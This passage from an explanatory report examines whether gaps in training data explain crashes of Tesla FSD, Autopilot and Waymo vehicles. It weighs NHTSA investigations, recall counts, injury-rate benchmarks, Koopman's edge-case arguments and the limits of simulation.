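Glare or fog that hides the car ahead may still be recognisable in the image, for example as a large white patch or a road that fades out after 40 metres. If the degradation detector fails to recognise glare, the cause may be a lack of training examples, even though the cameras could not record the car itself.

In a letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla about two versions of the detector, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it asked how large the training, validation and test sets were and how many examples showed fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asked how often each version was right or wrong, and at what threshold it reacted.

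A detector can fail despite excellent training data if its alert threshold is too high. Suppose it estimates a 60 per cent chance that the cameras are degraded, but engineers have set it to alert the driver only above 80 per cent. More examples might raise the estimate. Lowering the threshold would work immediately, but it would also cause more false alarms. NHTSA has asked Tesla about any changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility.

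The alert also has to make the driver act. According to the letter, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA wants to know why. If the detector recognised the glare and the driver overlooked a silent yellow message, the failure would be in the warning's design.

Tesla began working on an improved detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the Arizona crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. NHTSA has not said whether the improvement came from new training examples, a different threshold or something else.

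Tesla has since described changes to both its cameras and its training data. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that executives told investors in April 2026 that the company had changed cameras on older vehicles to address the visibility problem, which suggests the old cameras were part of the problem. In November 2026, Tesla began releasing FSD version 15, with an image-processing model trained on millions of internet videos. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes, in which Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions and better speed handling in bad weather. The notes give no separate result for glare, fog or dust, so we can't tell from them how much the additional videos helped in those conditions.

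### Parked emergency vehicles

Darkness alone explains little about the crashes in an earlier investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA opened that investigation in August 2021 after 11 crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles at scenes where emergency crews were working. Most happened after dark, but the scenes were marked with flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board. NHTSA upgraded the investigation in June 2022 and reported that, in the crashes with available video, drivers could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact.

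Eight seconds is ample time to stop, so on average the cameras recorded the hazard early enough. A sensor limit is therefore unlikely in most of the filmed cases. But this doesn't show whether Autopilot had not been trained on examples of parked fire engines, was designed to ignore stationary objects, or detected the fire engines and failed to brake.

NHTSA did not try to settle this. Its closing summary of April 2024 covered 956 crashes, of which it analysed 467 in detail:

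- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions, for example on a wet surface.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

The first group, 211 crashes, makes up 45 per cent of the 467. In nearly all of them, the system had presumably also failed to respond adequately to something in front of it, so the percentage does not separate crashes caused by drivers from those caused by perception failures. NHTSA gave no figure for perception failures because it was investigating whether Tesla did enough to keep drivers attentive.

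In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles and added alerts and checks on the driver's attention through a software update. It did not claim to have improved detection of emergency vehicles. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the remedy was adequate, partly because crashes had continued. Public testimony submitted to the Oregon Legislature lists both unrecognised vehicles and inattentive drivers among the causes of Autopilot crashes. This is consistent with NHTSA's findings but does not separate the two causes either.

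### Are automated cars worse at dawn and dusk?

Individual investigations cannot show whether poor light is unusually dangerous for automated vehicles in general. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) examined this question using records of 2,100 crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance systems and 35,113 involving human drivers, comparing crashes that were similar in other respects. At dawn or dusk, the odds of a crash were 5.25 times as high for automated driving systems as for human drivers, and when turning they were 1.98 times as high. In most other situations, the study found lower odds for the automated systems.

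Every vehicle in the data had crashed, so the study can compare the conditions in which automated and human-driven vehicles crashed, but not how often they crashed per mile. If 10 of 100 automated crashes happened at dusk, against 2 of 100 human ones, the odds ratio would be (10/90)/(2/98), or about 5.4. That could mean that automated cars handle dusk badly, or that they do five times as large a share of their driving at dusk as human drivers do.

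Reporting also differs, because companies testing automated vehicles in California must report even minor collisions, whereas many minor crashes between human drivers never reach the police. Dawn and dusk make up only a small part of the day, so the higher figure is probably based on few automated-vehicle crashes and could change considerably with more data.

Even if the effect is real, its cause is unclear. A low sun can saturate a camera, long shadows can cause errors in a model trained on too few examples of them, and other drivers may be more likely to run into a cautious robotaxi when they are dazzled. The finding about turns has no obvious connection with visibility and could equally reflect a problem in prediction or planning.

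### How much of this is missing data?

No published evidence firmly attributes any of the nine FSD crashes to missing training data. Tesla's estimate of three is the best available figure for how many might have gone differently with better software and the same cameras. Some or all of those three may have involved a gap in the detector's training data, but the estimate would be the same if the update had only changed a threshold. A better detector than Tesla's update might have caught some of the other six, so they can't all be assumed to reflect sensor limits.

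The nine may also be a poor sample. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes some went unreported. If Tesla cannot reliably find these crashes in its own records, it may have trouble selecting them as training examples. Senator Markey's office pointed out in a letter that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data, so the worst cases may be missing. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's investigation page were redacted or were requests for redaction, so outsiders can check little of this.

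Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. If they show that the detector was trained on almost no examples of low sun or dust, and that adding some made it react in time on the crash recordings, the share could rise well above a third. The gap would then be known, and it would be more in the data for recognising bad visibility than in the data for recognising cars and people.

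## How strong is this evidence, and does incompleteness matter if injury rates are low?

The cases show that automated vehicles have met conditions they could not handle, but not how common such conditions are or whether developers will ever stop finding new ones. Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same city streets. This suggests that any gaps in Waymo's training data have so far caused little injury where its cars drive most, but it does not show that the data are complete.

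### Which failures come to light

Investigators and reporters usually look into a failure because somebody was hurt or complained. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) warn in *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study, that the Uber and Cruise crashes may not represent the wider record. They read the descriptions companies filed with NHTSA of 736 crashes involving level 4 vehicles from 2021 to 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22 per cent of them to the police.

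Of those more serious crashes, 64 involved a Waymo car with no driver, and in 28 of these the Waymo car was standing still. The researchers considered the Waymo car the main contributor in five and possibly in another five. The other 54 probably reveal little about Waymo's training data. People who judge from the famous cases will therefore overestimate how often missing data cause crashes. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, argued in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not "a single viral video".

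Selection is less of a problem for the claim that a particular data set was incomplete, because one real gap is enough to establish that, however it was found. Selection can also hide gaps. Austin's school district learned how often Waymo cars were passing its buses only when it checked its cameras, and a car that misreads a condition on an empty road may leave no public record.

Successes are even harder to find, because nobody opens an investigation when a car copes with a scene unlike anything in its training data. Such successes would count against the premise that a learned system needs examples of every relevant condition, so their scarcity in the public record makes that premise look stronger than it is.

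### Obvious or unforeseeable?

After a crash, people disagree about whether anyone could have expected it. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes a familiar exchange in which a robotaxi's defenders call an incident rare and others reply that the same thing has happened to them. He proposes judging rarity by how often something appears in the training data instead of how often it occurs on the road. By this definition, anything under-represented in the data is an edge case, even an ordinary high-visibility vest if the developers avoided construction zones during training.

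This definition relies on a fact about the data set instead of opinions about rarity, but Koopman takes it too far. He adds that, unless equipment is defective, any mistake an automated vehicle makes is by definition an edge case it was under-trained on. By that reasoning, even Uber's decision to suppress emergency braking in Tempe would be explained by missing data. A mistake can't be evidence that missing data caused it if the definition already assumes that cause.

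A developer could guard better against hindsight by giving an auditor a dated list of conditions before releasing the software. After a failure, reviewers would compare the list with scenes from both crashes and uneventful trips, without knowing which were which. Without such a list, a failure may be labeled "unforeseen" only because an earlier warning never became public.

### Could the list be finite and merely unfinished?

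Someone could accept every failure in the record and still reject the open-world argument, because early failures would be expected whether or not the list of dangerous conditions has a practical end. There may be only a few hundred such conditions, and developers may be working through them.

Koopman (2018) illustrates the difference with two hypothetical cases. In both, cars meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average. The first case has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, and the second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. If there are *K* kinds and each occurs once in *m* miles, a fleet that drives *n* miles will meet about *K*(1 − e^(−*n*/*m*)) of them.

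| Miles driven | Kinds met if 100 exist | Kinds met if 100,000 exist |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 10 |
| 100 million | 63 | 100 |
| 300 million | 95 | 300 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 995 |

After 10 million miles, the two cases look the same. After a billion miles, developers with the short list have met each surprise about ten times and may have fixed them all, while developers with the long list have met 1 per cent of theirs. Fixing that 1 per cent would increase the average distance between surprises only from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

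The two hypotheses therefore differ in whether new kinds of failure keep appearing after many miles in the same places. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that if there are enough rare surprises (a "heavy tail"), repeatedly driving, failing and fixing may never achieve acceptable safety. This was a conjecture, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide about the real world.

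He has since written more confidently that the number of edge cases is infinite for practical purposes, partly because ordinary things combine in so many ways. For example, a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign is probably waiting to cross, but a worker holding a stop sign on a pole is telling the car to stay where it is. The example shows that a combination can change what a car should do, but not how many such combinations exist.

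### Seven conditions in 271 million miles

Waymo's recalls offer a rough test. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* describes the December 2025 school-bus recall as the company's fourth in two years, and Waymo filed four more in 2026. Two of these eight recalls concern closed freeway lanes, so together they cover seven distinct conditions.

The table places each condition in the period of its first reported incident. Mileage up to 2024 comes from Teoh and colleagues, the total at the end of 2025 from *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and the total in June 2026 from Waymo.

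| Period | Driverless miles | New conditions that led to a recall |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2024 | About 50 million | Chains and gates, towed pickup, utility pole |
| 2025 | About 121 million | School buses |
| January to June 2026 | About 101 million | Floods, closed freeway lanes, hidden police officer |

That is one new condition every 39 million miles. A steady rate would produce about one, three and three new conditions in the three periods. The actual counts were three, one and three, which are too small to distinguish a steady rate from a falling one. The November 2026 recalls don't add a new condition, since Waymo's cars had encountered closed lanes and the hidden officer by May.

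Waymo's expansion makes the trend even harder to interpret. The flood that prompted the recall was in San Antonio, which is not among the five areas in Waymo's published mileage. International Business Times UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) reports that Waymo operated in 11 US markets by then. The closed lanes were on freeways, where Waymo had offered rides only since November 2025. When these two conditions are included, new conditions appeared faster in 2026 than in 2025. Excluding them, the rate of new conditions falls from 6 per 100 million miles in the first period to about 1 in each of the others, which would suggest that few remain to be found.

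Both ways of counting are defensible. Leaving out the new territory helps show whether Waymo is finishing the list of rare conditions for its original streets. Including it helps show whether it is doing so for the service it now sells, though the mileage should then include every city.

Mileage is also a poor measure of exposure to seasonal conditions and citywide events. Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week by the time it had passed 170 million in total, but each city has only one winter a year. Running ten times as many cars in San Francisco would not have exposed Waymo to ten times as many citywide power cuts. A developer can also introduce a failure without driving anywhere new, as Waymo did when a software release in August 2025 made its cars pull away from stopped school buses.

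Ecologists estimate how many species they have not yet caught partly from how many they have caught only once. Their method assumes that catching a species once does not make it harder to catch again. The pickup, the pole and the hidden officer each appear in Waymo's filings as a single event, but Waymo changed its software after each one, so its cars had less chance to fail the same way again. These single events are therefore weaker evidence than they would normally be that many conditions remain undiscovered.

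A cleaner test would track failures on the same streets over time. Waymo could report each new kind of failure on Phoenix's ordinary roads, including harmless ones, along with how many miles it had driven there when the failure first occurred. It has driven 92 million driverless miles in Phoenix, more than in any other city. If new kinds kept appearing there at the same rate, after allowing for software changes, that would cast serious doubt on the finite-list hypothesis.

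### Waymo's injury record

The main objection to worrying about incomplete training data is that the cars already seem much safer than human drivers. According to Waymo, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance they had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the company's human benchmark, and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. Seven crashes injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 expected from the benchmark. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault.

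If gaps in the data were causing many injuries, the fleet's growth should have exposed them. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives the total for September 2025, and the fleet has driven more than half of its current mileage since then. BGR put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at about 91 per cent in late 2025, and Waymo (2026) put it at 94 per cent through March 2026. The latest figures also include Atlanta, a newer area, where Waymo reports 87 per cent fewer injury crashes over 8.6 million miles.

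Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them. Kusano and colleagues (2024) found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes and 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. Their 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types and finds a pattern consistent with those reductions. Because it doesn't use mileage, it can't show how often the cars crash.

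The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police reports. It found that Waymo's vehicles had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers. The reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent when it compared Waymo only with people driving recent car models.

The most independent check is the IIHS study, although it too relies on Waymo's mileage figures, because no other company publishes enough data. Teoh and colleagues found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68 per cent lower for Waymo. Its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower. The exception was Austin, where Waymo's crash rate was 3 per cent higher, but this figure is based on only two Waymo crashes.

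### How much could the benchmarks be wrong?

Human drivers report a smaller share of their crashes than robotaxi companies do. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) cites the IIHS as saying that about half of all human crashes, and a third of those with injuries, go unreported. Waymo adjusts its human injury rate for this underreporting, but not its human rates of serious injuries or airbag crashes, so human drivers probably look somewhat safer than they are on those two measures.

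The estimated human crash rate depends heavily on the method. Waymo's benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS calculated 1.49. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars spend most of their time. The IIHS researchers did neither, but they also left out Waymo crashes that they thought nobody would have reported, so both rates were lower and the percentage reduction was almost the same. Even in a deliberately harsh comparison between Waymo's own count, 0.67 per million miles, and the IIHS's human rate, the cars would have 55 per cent fewer injury crashes.

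Other differences favour Waymo. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS's 64 crashes had no occupants who could be injured. About 48 per cent of those crashes were on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. The average human driver is also a low standard. Koopman (2023) cites figures in which alcohol was a factor in 28 per cent of cases and speed in 26 per cent, and argues that an automated vehicle should be compared with an unimpaired, attentive driver in a new car.

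If these objections are right, Waymo's advantage could be considerably smaller than reported, but it is unlikely to disappear. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries where human drivers would have had 58. If three separate biases had each doubled the human figure, correcting for them would lower it to about seven, still more than twice Waymo's.

The gaps in coverage are more serious for the argument about training data. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and none of its five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on roads the company has already mapped. Waymo does not give a separate rate for deaths because it has not driven far enough. At the 2019 US average of 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles, which Koopman's slides also cite, Waymo's whole distance would result in only about three deaths.

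Koopman (2025) also objects in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update or change in the surroundings could invalidate the evidence from earlier mileage. Taken strictly, this objection would rule out learning anything from the record of a car whose software changes often. A steady injury rate across many releases is reasonable evidence that Waymo's testing catches most dangerous changes, though it missed the one that caused the school-bus violations.

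### How a low average can hide missing data

Suppose a dangerous condition occurs once in 50 million miles on average. A fleet that has driven 5 million miles, about as far as Cruise's had when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, has about a 90 per cent chance (e^(−0.1)) of never having encountered it. If 100 such conditions exist, the fleet will encounter one of them every 500,000 miles on average. After 5 million miles it will have had about ten of these encounters, nearly all with different conditions, and about 90 of the conditions will not yet have occurred. The assumed rate of once in 50 million miles falls within Cruise's estimate that its collision could recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles.

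Waymo's fleet has almost certainly driven enough miles to have met any given condition that occurs once every 50 million miles on its usual streets. But there is still about a 76 per cent chance that the fleet has never met a given condition that occurs once every billion miles.

Waymo argues that if its cars could not handle many of the challenging situations people meet in a lifetime of driving, their crash rates would not be so low. This argument is persuasive for common situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. It is much weaker for a situation that the fleet has met once or never, because failing in it would barely change the overall crash rate.

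The injury rate does limit how much harm the missing conditions can do, even if nobody has identified them. The 100 conditions in the example would produce two events per million miles. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles from all causes, so at most about a third of those events could cause injuries. The cars have had three serious-injury crashes in 271 million miles, which puts the true rate below about 3 per 100 million miles with 95 per cent confidence, compared with 21 for human drivers. These limits apply only if the cars keep driving in similar conditions.

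A fleet can also have a low average injury rate and still cause new kinds of harm. Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over some distance. A robotaxi fleet avoids 90 of them but adds eight that no attentive person would have caused, for example by pulling over with someone underneath the car. Its total is 18, which is 82 per cent lower. Cars trained on data with serious gaps could achieve this if they were good enough at avoiding common crashes. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that companies must deal with such "risk hot-spots" as well as the average. Children getting off school buses are one example.

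Many of the failures behind Waymo's recalls don't appear in the injury figures. Its cars entered closed freeway lanes 24 times without hurting anyone. Koopman regards a potentially severe event as a safety problem even when no harm results, because "getting lucky doesn't scale". A hundred harmless entries would be some evidence that the danger per entry is low, but they would not show what happens when workers are in the lane.

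Averages are also less reassuring when thousands of cars run the same software. Human drivers' mistakes are mostly independent, but a rare condition that affects a whole city could cause every robotaxi there to make the same mistake at once. One such event that caused 55 serious crashes would cancel Waymo's entire advantage over its benchmark so far. Nothing close to this has happened. In San Francisco's power cut, the shared failure was to stop and wait, which mostly caused traffic jams.

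Incomplete training data matter less when a regulator is deciding whether Waymo should continue operating on streets where it has driven tens of millions of miles, because the injury record already includes the effect of any gaps. They matter more when a company wants to enter a snowy city or open a freeway service, where it has no such record. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies.

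### Can simulation supply the missing scenes?

Developers reply that they can generate rare events instead of waiting for them. Waymo's 2026 work on a "world model", a learned model that produces artificial driving scenes, follows this approach. A simulator can produce many floods quickly without endangering anyone.

Some simulators are also designed to find failures that no engineer has described. *TeraSim* (2025) generates ordinary traffic in which dangerous situations can arise without being predefined. Its developers ran about 6,000 tests of the planning software in Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The simulated vehicle crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver.

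In that experiment, the planner received a correct description of every object and traffic light. The experiment could therefore reveal planner failures caused by new combinations of movements, but not failures to recognise a person or object.

Nearly all the scenes that random simulation produces are safe, which DNV, a risk-assurance company, describes as another problem with the method. Engineers can make dangerous scenes more frequent and then correct the results. If a scene normally occurs once in 50 million miles, they can make it occur once in 1,000 simulated miles, then divide the failure rate by 50,000 to estimate the real one. But they need to know how common the scene is on real roads. Multiplying the frequency also has no effect on a scene that their traffic model never produces, such as a pickup towed at an odd angle.

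An engineer can propose only the simulated scenes he or she thinks of, and the open-world argument relies on this limit. A model trained on enormous amounts of video might combine things that no engineer would. But the model also learned from data, and nobody can show that those data cover everything on the road. Its scenes must also be accurate in the ways that affect how the car should drive. A simulated flood may look convincing but misrepresent how the water's appearance relates to its depth.

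Records of human crashes are another source of scenes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and reports that its simulated car avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the situations that kill human drivers, but it can't reveal failures peculiar to the software, such as treating a car stopped for a school bus as an obstruction.

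Simulation is probably most useful after someone has identified a kind of condition, because it can then generate variants that cars might take years to encounter on the road. For example, Waymo's cars encountered several kinds of freeway lane closure, and a simulator could vary the cones, signs, police cars and lighting in thousands of ways before the next closure.

Koopman doubts that training will solve the problem of rare events in the foreseeable future. He regards developers' use of remote assistants as an admission that they can't catch every edge case. An assistant can help with a scene that nobody predicted, but usually only if the car requests help. Learned systems tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar scenes, so a car in a condition it has never encountered may not detect that it needs help.
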